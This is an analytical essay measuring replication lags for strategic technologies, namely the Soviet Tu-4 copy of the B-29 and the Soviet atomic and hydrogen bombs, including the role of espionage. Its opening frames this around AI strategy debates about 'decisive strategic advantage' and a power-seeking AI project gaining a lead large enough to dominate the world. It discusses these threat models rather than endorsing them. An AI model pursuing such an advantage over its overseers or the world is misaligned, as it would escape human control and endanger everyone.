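# How long rivals took to match strategic technologies, from the atomic bomb to AI

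## What counts as replication and how a lag is dated

A technological lead is the period during which one country or firm can do something important that its rivals cannot. Many leads end when a rival builds the same thing. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the gap for other strategic technologies has ranged from a few months to several decades. Military planners and, more recently, people who study artificial intelligence have tried to measure such gaps. Their figures depend heavily on which two events they measure between.

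The length of a lag matters because the value of a lead depends on what its owner can do before rivals catch up. Defence ministries have to weigh that value against the cost of gaining the lead. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow 2017), a thesis for a US Air Force graduate school, asked how long a new technological edge could be expected to last, given a Pentagon plan to spend at least $18 billion over five years to gain one.

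The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the book. Whether an AI project could get that far ahead depends on its lead over the next project and on how fast both are progressing. The essay *The polarity problem* compares how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power with how long the next one takes to appear.

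*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that at several points in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had stood thirty years earlier. Kokotajlo notes, for example, that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent lead would be roughly four months to three years. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast of that speed-up Kokotajlo borrowed, had already given reasons for doubt in a guest passage for KatjaGrace. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it to themselves, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else.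 The dispute is partly about how much a project can gain during a lead and partly about how long leads last, and there is a historical record on the second question.

### Clocks and channels

*Replication lag* is the time between a leader reaching a defined milestone and a rival reaching it. Two versions are in common use, often without a label. The *test-to-test lag* runs from the leader's first successful test, run or flight to the rival's. The *service-to-service lag* runs from the leader's first operational use or volume production to the rival's.

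*Effort time* measures the rival alone: it runs from the decision to build the technology in earnest to the rival's own first success. It fits inside the test-to-test lag in a simple way:

test-to-test lag = (rival's decision date − leader's success date) + effort time

The term in brackets is the time from the leader's success to the start of the rival's programme. It is negative if the rival started before the leader succeeded, so a long and difficult programme can still show a short lag.

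The *counterfactual lag* is the lag that would have occurred if a particular route to the technology had been unavailable. The time that route saved is the counterfactual lag minus the actual lag. Nobody can observe a counterfactual lag, so every figure for one is an estimate.

The routes themselves are called *channels* below, and there are six:

- Espionage: Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, spied for the Soviet Union.
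- Publication: physicists reported the experiments that led to nuclear fission in open journals, as Brow recounts.
- Captured hardware: three American B-29 bombers came down intact in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and the Soviet Union kept them.
- Recruited or captured people: in 1947 a former German test pilot, Wolfgang Ziese, flew an experimental Soviet rocket plane, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*.
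- Sale or licence: Soviet engine makers had for years built engines under licence from the American firm Wright, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).
- Independent work: British and German engineers developed radar in the 1930s, each side largely ignorant of the other's progress.

Real programmes mix these. The Soviet copy of the B-29 drew on at least two of them, although it is usually remembered as a pure case of captured hardware.

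### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress, the bomber that later attacked Hiroshima, first flew in September 1942 and entered combat on 5 June 1944 with a raid on Bangkok. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok on its way back from Manchuria. The Soviet Union was at peace with Japan and wanted to remain so, so it interned the crew and kept the aircraft. Two more flyable B-29s followed before the end of the year. The Soviet Union had already asked for heavy bombers under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies, but the United States had refused every time.

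On 22 June 1945 the Soviet government ordered an exact copy of the B-29, and Stalin allowed two years for the work. The designer Andrei Tupolev had to drop his own long-range bomber, the "64", and take charge. His team dismantled one B-29, grounded a second for reference and went on flying the third. According to Smithsonian magazine, they had some 105,000 parts to analyse and photograph, and the project took 40,000 detailed drawings and involved about 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes.

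This was *reverse engineering*, working out how to make a product by taking a specimen apart. A specimen shows what to make, but the copier still has to work out how to make it in its own factories. The B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, a gauge that Soviet plants could not produce, so Tupolev used sheet of between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres and still kept the finished aircraft within one percent of the original's weight. Soviet industry could not make the oversize tyres either, so agents bought them on the war-surplus market in the West. The team fitted a Soviet engine descended from the licensed Wright engines rather than copying the B-29's. The copy, which became known as the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, a month before Stalin's deadline.

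| Clock | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test to test | B-29 first flight, September 1942 | Tu-4 first flight, May 1947 | 4 years 8 months |
| Service to service | B-29 first combat, June 1944 | Tu-4 in service, about 1949 | about 5 years |
| Effort time | Order to copy, June 1945 | Tu-4 first flight, May 1947 | 1 year 11 months |

The middle row is the least certain. Smithsonian magazine describes the Tu-4 as truly operational "in 1948 and 1949". Flight tests continued through 1949 and deployment began only that year, according to *Tu-4 BULL*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists. The service lag could be anywhere from three and a half to five and a half years, depending on the month chosen.

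The test-to-test lag between the B-29 and its Soviet copy was 56 months, but the copying took only the last 23. For the first 22 months the Soviet Union had no B-29 to copy, and for the next 11 it had one but had not ordered a copy. Even if Tupolev's team had finished the job in twelve months, the lag would have been 45 months.

The Soviets then slowly turned the flying prototype into a working fleet, contending with overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that failed to extend. Meanwhile, the standard for a strategic bomber was rising. The Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight, and the arrival of jets and the losses of American B-29s in the Korean War persuaded the Soviets that it was obsolete. Jet bombers began to replace it in 1954, about five years after it entered service.

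It is harder to estimate how long the Soviet Union would have taken if no B-29 had landed at Vladivostok. Tupolev thought his own "64" could beat the American aircraft on range and payload, but he was judging his own design. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the "64" as behind schedule and short of essential bombing and navigation equipment, and holds that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its atomic bombs "for many years". The magazine's account seems likelier, but the "64" was never finished, and "many years" is too vague to give a lag. Some of the credit for the Tu-4 also belongs to the engine licences, which long predated the landings.

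### Where the dates go wrong

The B-29 is an easy case, with a known first flight on each side and a written order in between. Most others are messier.

The choice of milestone can change a lag by years. If the milestone is dropping an atomic bomb instead of the first flight, the lag between the B-29 (August 1945) and the Tu-4 (October 1951) is six years and two months. The line can blur even for nuclear weapons, which Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* reasonably calls a "binary technology" because a country either has them or does not. Historians still disagree about which Soviet test was the first true hydrogen bomb. For a technology that improves by degrees, such as radar or a computer chip, somebody has to choose a threshold, usually already knowing what lag each choice will give.

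Secrecy hides when the leader first had a technology. The United States acknowledged its stealth fighter only in November 1988, after years of hidden work, so counting from the announcement makes any rival look faster than it was. The follower's secrecy also distorts the lag. Western analysts estimated that the Tu-4 had begun flight tests in 1945, two years too early. When three Tu-4s flew over Moscow in August 1947, foreign observers at first took them for the interned American aircraft. They recognized the copy because a fourth aircraft in the fly-past was a passenger version that Boeing had never built. A lag calculated from intelligence estimates of the time may therefore be wrong at both ends, and a later historian with open archives can get a different answer even if everyone was careful.

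Some rivals never try to match a technology. Germany decided during the war not to pursue an atomic bomb in earnest because, as Brow explains, it could not spare the resources. It would be absurd to say that Germany has lagged the United States by eighty years, yet leaving such countries out of a table makes the technology look easier to copy than it was. Successful cases can have a milder form of the same problem. The Soviet Union led the world in large bombers in the 1930s, but it turned to smaller aircraft to fight the German invasion, and by the spring of 1945 it had perhaps 32 serviceable four-engine bombers. Much of the Tu-4's lag reflects that wartime decision rather than the difficulty of building a B-29. Effort time corrects for this, but only if the decision to start can be dated. The Tu-4's effort time is 23 months if counted from the order to copy the B-29, but about four years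 if counted from 1943, when, according to FAS, Soviet work on a long-range bomber began.

Finally, two countries may reach a technology by separate paths at nearly the same time, and then the words "leader" and "follower" mislead. German radar sets of the late 1930s were more advanced than British ones, but Britain was first to connect its stations to a control system that sent fighters where they were needed. Because which country led depends on whether the milestone is the quality of the equipment or a working air-defence system, it makes little sense to ask how long either took to "match" the other.

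The recorded lags also depend on which cases get studied, and famous cases are a poor sample. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, introduces the bomb as one of the "most famous and well-studied" examples of its kind. A technology gets remembered as a race when the stakes were high, somebody won, and a rival tried hard enough to come second. That favours cases in which a great power committed enormous resources, which ought to make the recorded lags shorter than usual. But fame also favours conspicuous leads, which biases the record towards longer lags, because two laboratories that finished a month apart seldom get a book about their rivalry. It is unclear which bias is stronger. Projects that failed and technologies that no rival thought worth copying are mostly missing from the record, so the famous cases can show what is possible but not how likely it is.

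### Earlier attempts to measure leads

The fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of strategically important technology races, based on bombs and space projects. It compares the dates at which countries reached the same achievement, so it is a test-to-test measure in the terms used above. KatjaGrace reports his conclusion that leading projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom wanted to know whether an AI project could complete its rise within a gap of that size. The date of first success is sensible to record for that purpose, though it doesn't show when the rival began or how it caught up.

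Brow measured something else. He took three cases (early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft) and asked how long the leader's *advantage* lasted. An advantage can end because a rival builds the same thing. It can also end because of a *countermeasure*, a means of cancelling the technology without copying it. He compared the cases on four variables:

- political context, meaning the rivalries and alliances of the day;
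- scientific capacity, industrial base and resources, for which he used a standard index of each state's share of world military and industrial strength;
- security, or how well the leader kept its secrets;
- systemic integration, or how well the leader built the technology into its forces and strategy.

Brow's durations were about nine months for British radar in 1940, four years for the American atomic monopoly, and the period from the mid-1980s to 2002 for stealth. The end points vary widely in quality. The atomic monopoly ended when the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in August 1949. The radar figure is meant to cover the Battle of Britain, which historians usually date from July to October, well short of nine months. For stealth, Brow chose 2002 because a Washington think-tank published its first public papers that year on "anti-access" strategies, the layered defences with which China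 and Russia hoped to keep American forces at a distance. A publication date is a weak marker for the end of a military advantage, and this one did not require any rival to have flown a stealth aircraft.

He concluded that integration and an unstable political setting mattered most, and that secrecy added only a little time. Three cases are too few to rank four variables. The result also depends partly on the measure. If a study times useful advantage in war, skill at using the technology will naturally rank near the top, whereas a study of how fast rivals copied might have given secrecy more weight.

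In his essay, Kokotajlo assumed, without data, that a one-year lead over the second-best project is normal in technology. He argued that a leader could extend its lead by keeping its own discoveries private while using everything that others published. Spies and leaks would work against this, but he pointed out that the Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years. Later in 2019 he asked readers how common it is for a company or research project to be roughly three or more years ahead of its nearest competitor. He excluded niche technologies that nobody else wanted, asked especially for cases resembling advanced AI, and said that solid statistics would be best of all. Examples of long leads alone can't show how common such leads are, because that also requires counting the projects that were two months ahead or level with their rivals.

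The three sets of numbers therefore cannot be pooled. Bostrom's are intervals between first successes, Brow's are durations of usefulness, and Kokotajlo was looking for a proportion. Even Brow's three figures should not be averaged. Their mean is roughly seven years, but it combines a wartime season, a monopoly that a rival broke by building the same weapon, and an edge that other countries wore down with better air defences. Only his atomic figure closely matches a test-to-test lag, because it is the only one for which he ended the advantage on the date of the rival's first success.

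## The atomic bomb

The American monopoly of the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks. It began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime bomb programme, exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan. Each country first had to get a nuclear reactor working, which the Americans did in December 1942 and the Soviets in December 1946. Both then took a little over two and a half years to build and test a bomb, so the Soviet Union remained about four years behind.

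According to the dates Ord lists, Britain first tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. They trailed the United States by roughly seven, fifteen and nineteen years. France and China committed to building a weapon only in the 1950s, so much of their lag came from starting late.

### Why the material cost more than the design

A nuclear explosion needs *fissile material*, whose atoms split easily enough to keep a fast chain reaction going. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the usable kind, uranium-235. It is chemically identical to the rest, so a factory has to sort the two by a slight difference in weight, over and over. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor. Chemists can extract it, but the used fuel is so radioactive that they have to work by remote control.

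In Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs, Oak Ridge, the Tennessee complex that mainly enriched uranium, accounted for 60 percent. Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state, accounted for 20 percent, and Los Alamos, where the designers worked, for 4 percent. Most of the money went on building plants rather than running them. Early estimates were far too low. In 1941 a British committee priced a uranium plant at less than a fortieth of what the American ones cost. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov guessed that a bomb programme would cost about as much as his country's largest hydroelectric plant, an estimate that Brow says was several orders of magnitude too low.

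Cost is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Ord separates "insight", which a few gifted people can supply suddenly, from "grind", which takes money and labour. Designing the plutonium bomb took much insight, and no wartime government could have found many more scientists who were good enough, at any price. But a rival who steals the insight still has to do the grind. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Stalin stripped factories from Central and Eastern Europe, but none of them made fissile material.

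### What the spies passed on

In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Soviet intelligence got a summary to Moscow that autumn, about as early as American scientists saw the findings, but the Soviet government did nothing with it for a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin ordered a small project only on 28 September 1942, and Kurchatov soon took charge of it.

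The most valuable secrets may have been the ones that corrected mistakes. Ord finds that several national programmes lost years to wrong assumptions that nobody rechecked. Germany and Britain both mismeasured graphite and wrongly ruled it out as a reactor material. The Americans told the British about the error, but the Germans never discovered it. Soviet physicists had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which put reactors out of reach, and they didn't know about plutonium. In March 1943 they learned from intelligence reports about plutonium and that a reactor didn't need enriched uranium, which opened the cheaper route to a bomb.

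Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began passing British atomic research to the Soviets in 1941. He arrived at Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944 and supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, as well as some work on the hydrogen bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, independently approached Soviet intelligence that autumn. His material was less detailed, but OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes it as an important confirmation of what Fuchs had sent. Neither man knew about the other, or about David Greenglass, a machinist at the same laboratory who was also spying. Their independence was useful to the Soviet secret police chief, who feared a trap. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet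 Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019), so the list may be incomplete.

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. He proposed lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the work themselves, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of a book by the historian David Holloway. This let the managers check Soviet results against the stolen ones. A match gave them more confidence in both the physicist and the spy, and a mismatch had to be investigated. The stolen material came to 10,000 typed pages by one Soviet estimate, but it saved less labour than that volume suggests because, as the historian Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015), the Soviets redid all of the work independently.

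### Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and captured uranium

By bombing Hiroshima, the Americans revealed one of the most important secrets, that an atomic bomb would work. A government could now pay for a bomb project knowing that it could succeed. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. In August Stalin signed a decree that turned the Soviet work into a crash programme, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

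On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it to set out what its scientists could and could not talk about. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out how the plutonium bomb worked. Ord judges that it would have greatly helped many other countries, but the Soviets already knew much of it and used it mainly to confirm their spies' reports. The censors accidentally revealed one new thing to them by removing a sentence about a problem in running reactors from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised that the problem mattered.

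Earlier publications helped rivals less consistently. Soviet physicists published their measurements of graphite in an American journal in 1940, but the countries that most needed them seem not to have noticed. The Soviets overlooked an American paper that pointed towards plutonium until espionage led them to it three years later. The young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov did notice that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and he wrote to warn Stalin in April 1942.

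Uranium ore was a much greater worry. Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get enough. After the German surrender, a Soviet team that included the physicist Yulii Khariton had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. American troops had already removed 1,000 tons from territory that was due to pass to the Soviets. Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that the Neustadt find saved a year on the first reactor. The figure is second-hand, and saving a year on an experimental reactor did not necessarily save a year on the bomb, but it is as large as the lower estimates of the time saved by all Soviet espionage.

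About 200 German specialists also went to the Soviet Union. The most prominent was Nikolaus Riehl, who helped set up the plant that made uranium metal and became a Hero of Socialist Labour when the bomb worked. But getting enough ore depended more on miners than on experts. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in their zone of Germany. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. The Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 at its peak.

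### Independent Soviet work

Soviet physicists could use the stolen material because their own work was already well advanced. Before the German invasion of June 1941, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had worked out in an unpublished paper that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. The same finding had convinced the British that a bomb was practical, and the two physicists reached it months before any MAUD material arrived in Moscow.

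The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was virtually identical in design to the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945. Soviet designers also had their own improved design, which they tested on 24 September 1951. It yielded 38 kilotons, compared with about 21 for the Nagasaki bomb.

### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates say espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone in a magazine interview in November 1950, as the newspaper story *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported. The Department of Energy history puts the total at 12 to 18 months or more. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, gives "a year or two". The two later estimates are not independent, since both draw on Holloway's book, and Dean spoke four decades before Soviet archives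 began to open. According to Carnegie Quarterly's account of the same book, the Soviets would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which could raise the saving to three years.

The historian Richard Rhodes estimated that spying saved the Soviets two years. Ord explains that their spies told them about plutonium in March 1943, 29 months before they would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945. Kurchatov could not use all of that head start, because in 1943 he had only about 20 scientists and the country had only a couple of tonnes of uranium.

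The improved design suggests a similar figure. The Soviets' own bomb was ready in 1951, two years after the copy, so copying may have saved about two years. This estimate is also uncertain. The designers had learned from building the copy, so without espionage they might have taken longer. They had also been working on two bombs, and might have finished their own sooner if it had been the only one.

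Uranium limited what any of this could achieve. A bomb needs both a design and the material to put in it, so:

date of first bomb = the later of (date the design is ready, date enough material is ready)

If fissile material is the last part of a bomb to be ready, a stolen design that arrives two years early does not make the bomb ready any sooner. Wellerstein points out that making the material is the bulk of the work, and that the Soviets had to figure out most of it themselves. Gordin adds that American control of the known uranium significantly hampered them. On this argument, the secrets that mattered were those about plutonium and reactors, because they changed how the Soviets made the material.

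Whether the design secrets also saved time depends on when Soviet designers would have finished without them. If they would have finished in 1951, the plutonium would have been ready two years before the design, and Fuchs and Hall made a real difference. If they would have had a workable design by 1949, the secrets saved almost nothing. Wellerstein considers the saving very hard to quantify because the Soviets repeated the work, and the estimate of one to two years is best read as informed guesswork.

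### Britain as a comparison

Britain's programme is a partial test of how much design knowledge helps. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos brought home *tacit knowledge*, the skill that documents and drawings do not convey. Fuchs returned in 1946 to work on the British programme while still spying for Moscow, so both countries benefited from what he knew. That year the US Atomic Energy Act cut Britain off from further American information. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

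Ore is unlikely to explain the difference, because Britain was a partner in the Anglo-American trust that had bought up most of the known supply. In 1946 Britain lacked the factories. This fits the view that factories, rather than designs, determined how long rivals took.

However, budgets and priorities confound the comparison. British ministers did not decide to build a bomb until January 1947, nearly a year and a half after Stalin's decree. The effort then took about five years and nine months, compared with four years for the Soviets. But Britain was close to bankruptcy and had no equivalent of Stalin's labour force, and those constraints alone could account for the remaining gap. The British case shows that people who know how a bomb works can still be years away from having one, though what Britain learned at Los Alamos may have saved it time.

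### What the Americans expected

In September 1945 Groves thought the Soviets would need seven to ten years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told Congress that another great power would take five to twenty years, and in November he said fifteen to twenty for a Soviet programme run in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter". He had taken advice from the companies that built his plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a meeting on 1 June 1945 at which a vice president of Union Carbide estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one his firm ran at Oak Ridge. The president of DuPont, which had built Hanford, said "at least four or five years" for a plutonium works, assuming that they had the basic plans. DuPont's lower figure was almost exactly right, as the Soviets had good information and took the plutonium route.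 But in 1948 Groves claimed in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would not have got a bomb within a decade even with a full set of American blueprints.

Several scientists made more accurate estimates. Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, told Congress in 1945 that it might take six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five, until 1951. But others with more access to secrets were as wrong as Groves. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come".

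The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 it told President Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that mid-1950 was remotely possible and mid-1953 most probable. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the agency repeated the mid-1953 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr notes that it did so again on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

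The analysts were right that uranium was the bottleneck, the input that set the pace of the Soviet programme. But they underestimated the Soviet supply because they relied on pre-war geological surveys. They had better evidence from January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Chemists use such calcium to extract uranium metal, and the entire United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts set this aside because they estimated that the Soviets did not have enough ore. They also discounted the German specialists and the spies.

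One of their calculations came close to the actual date. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had, at best, just got a small reactor running. They added the time the Americans had taken to go from reactor to bomb, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. But they treated this as the worst case and settled on a much later date. The reactor had in fact been running since December 1946, and the same calculation starting from that month gives the summer of 1949.

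Gordin thinks the obstacles Groves described were real and slowed the Soviets most. But Groves had not accounted for a dictator who could force an impoverished economy to put the bomb first. Forecasters also tended to repeat "five years" from one year to the next without moving the starting point. Some meant five years to a first test and others five years to a stockpile, so they agreed less than they seemed to.

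### The Soviet lag on three clocks

| Clock | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test to test | First American test, July 1945 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Service to service | Hiroshima, August 1945 | A handful of deliverable Soviet bombs, end of 1951 | about 6 years |
| Effort time | Stalin's decree, August 1945 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years |

The effort time would be almost seven years if counted from Stalin's order of September 1942, but for most of the war the project was too small to count as a serious attempt. The service lag depends on how many bombs make a usable force. Burr dates Soviet production in quantity to 1953, and even in 1960, according to Brow, the Soviet Union had 354 strategic warheads and the United States had 3,127. If espionage saved one to two years, the *counterfactual lag* without it would have been about five to six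 years between the two countries' first tests.

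## The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb nine months after the United States, three years after it, or six months before it, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Historians agree on the dates of the tests but disagree about which ones to compare.

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, gets part of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms, whereas an atomic bomb relies on fission alone. A hydrogen bomb still needs a fission bomb to start the fusion. A single-stage design combines fission and fusion in one assembly, which limits how powerful it can be. In a two-stage design, which all modern hydrogen bombs use, a fission bomb sets off a separate fusion stage, and designers can make the weapon almost as powerful as they like.

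### Which tests to compare

The United States exploded the first two-stage device, known as Mike, in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. It weighed about 80 tons, and no aircraft could have carried it. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a single-stage bomb that its designers called the Layer Cake. It was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, though far weaker than Mike, and a bomber could carry it. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955. *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) points out that this bomb, unlike Mike, was dropped from an aircraft. The Americans first dropped a two-stage weapon in May 1956.

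| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large thermonuclear test, of any design | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| First two-stage test | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| First air drop of a two-stage weapon | May 1956 | November 1955 | 6-month Soviet lead |

For decades, the shortest estimate of the lag was the popular one. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who put the Soviet test "a scant nine months" after the American test. When France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, Time magazine still dated the Soviet bomb to 1953.

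Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, thought this was wrong. He had chaired the American panel that studied fallout from the August 1953 test and concluded within weeks that the bomb had only one stage. He argued in *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) that corresponding designs were three years apart.

*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) argues that American experts also had political reasons to play down the Layer Cake. If the Soviets had nearly caught up by 1953, then Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the weapon, could blame Oppenheimer and others for delaying it. Carson Mark, who succeeded Bethe at Los Alamos, saw no reason not to call the Layer Cake a hydrogen bomb. Its designers took it seriously enough to spend two years on a much larger version. They had that version ready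 by August 1955, but scrapped it untested once the two-stage bomb had worked.

Three years is the best figure for how long the Soviets took to match the American invention, because it compares like with like. The Soviet lead in air drops is the least informative of the three figures. The Americans had tested two-stage weapons on the ground in 1954, so the later date of their first air drop mostly reflects when they chose to do it.

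### What Fuchs knew in 1946

Fuchs attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946 and left for Britain in June. The conference reviewed Teller's design, called the Super. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues did the calculations properly and found that the design would not work. Ulam and Teller came up with the two-stage design only in early 1951, nearly five years after Fuchs left.

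In a secret history written in May 1952, Bethe concluded that if the Soviets had built a programme on what Fuchs told them, "it must have led to the same failure". Hirsch and Mathews (1990) got the document partly declassified and emphasised it in *The H-Bomb*.

Soviet records largely bear Bethe out. Soviet theorists pursued a version of the Super, which they called the Tube, until the winter of 1953–54. Fuchs's information had helped to keep good physicists working on this unworkable design. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the 1955 bomb, wrote in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that the decision to abandon the Tube was the pivotal event that turned the laboratory towards a two-stage design.

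However, the Soviets also received something more useful from Fuchs in 1948, a description of a design he had worked on with the mathematician John von Neumann. It contained one element of the eventual solution, though neither country could tell in advance that this element was the important one. Teller cited the work in 1952 to argue that Fuchs could have helped the Soviets a great deal. Goncharov explains that it didn't help them because their designers thought they could get the same result more simply, so they made Fuchs's version a backup and never analysed it. The Americans returned to a similar design in late 1949 and built a test around it, which led Teller towards his part of the 1951 idea.

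Espionage had more influence on when the Soviets started. Intelligence reports prompted their first inquiries in 1945, and Fuchs's documents led to the first government resolutions in 1948. But Soviet leaders did not order a bomb until President Truman publicly committed the United States to one on 31 January 1950. Their decree came less than four weeks later.

### Whether the fallout gave it away

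If Fuchs could not have supplied the two-stage idea, the Soviets either thought of it themselves or got it some other way. Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the United States had revealed it by testing the bomb. An atmospheric test scatters debris around the world, and anyone who collects some has a sample of the weapon's remains. Collecting fallout is therefore similar to capturing hardware, although the explosion has destroyed the device.

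American scientists used fallout to identify the type of bomb the Soviets had exploded in 1949, and Bethe's panel did the same in 1953. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, urged the government to postpone Mike and later testified that he was sure the test had helped the Soviets. Mike's debris included two previously unknown elements, formed by an extraordinarily dense burst of neutrons. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have worked out the principle of the bomb from such evidence. He thought the Soviets would then have needed about three years to build their own. Because the Americans had reached their design through what he called "a series of accidents", he also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets had taken the same path unaided.

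Bethe gave Britain as an example of a country that had learned the secret this way. He recalled British scientists telling him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the November 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them. The timing is plausible, since Britain's first fully successful two-stage test came two years later, in November 1957. But the account is secondhand, and Bethe gave it from memory decades later.

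Other experts doubted that fallout was enough. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 1991) argued that the neutron evidence alone would not lead an analyst to the answer, but that it might with a further clue. Carson Mark doubted that the Soviets could have worked out Mike's construction from its debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. By then even Teller thought that Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, could have invented the bomb without help from Fuchs or anyone else. Recognising a design is also easier than discovering one. Bethe's panel was looking at a design close to a layered bomb that Teller had proposed in 1946, whereas Soviet analysts in 1952 would have been looking at one they had not yet thought of.

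The Soviet physics journal that had translated Hirsch and Mathews's article hoped that the country's own weapon designers would respond. Five years later they did, in Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996), *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. Khariton had been scientific head of the weapons laboratory since 1946, and he and his colleagues maintained that the work was independent. Veterans have an interest in saying so, and the documents that Goncharov cites are better evidence. They show what the laboratory was doing after Mike:

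- On 2 December 1952, a month after the test, Beria wrote that the Americans had apparently tested something of the Layer Cake type. He ordered more effort on the Layer Cake.
- In November 1953 the government ordered a larger single-stage bomb.
- In January 1954 Sakharov and Zeldovich sketched a two-stage bomb, but their memo missed the principle that would make it work.
- In March and April 1954 the laboratory found that principle.

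Soviet designers spent the year after the Mike test on single-stage bombs, which they would probably not have done if they had learned the secret of the two-stage design from its fallout. Viktor Davidenko had also been pressing the theorists to consider two stages since 1952, and according to Goncharov the search for a two-stage design began before Mike.

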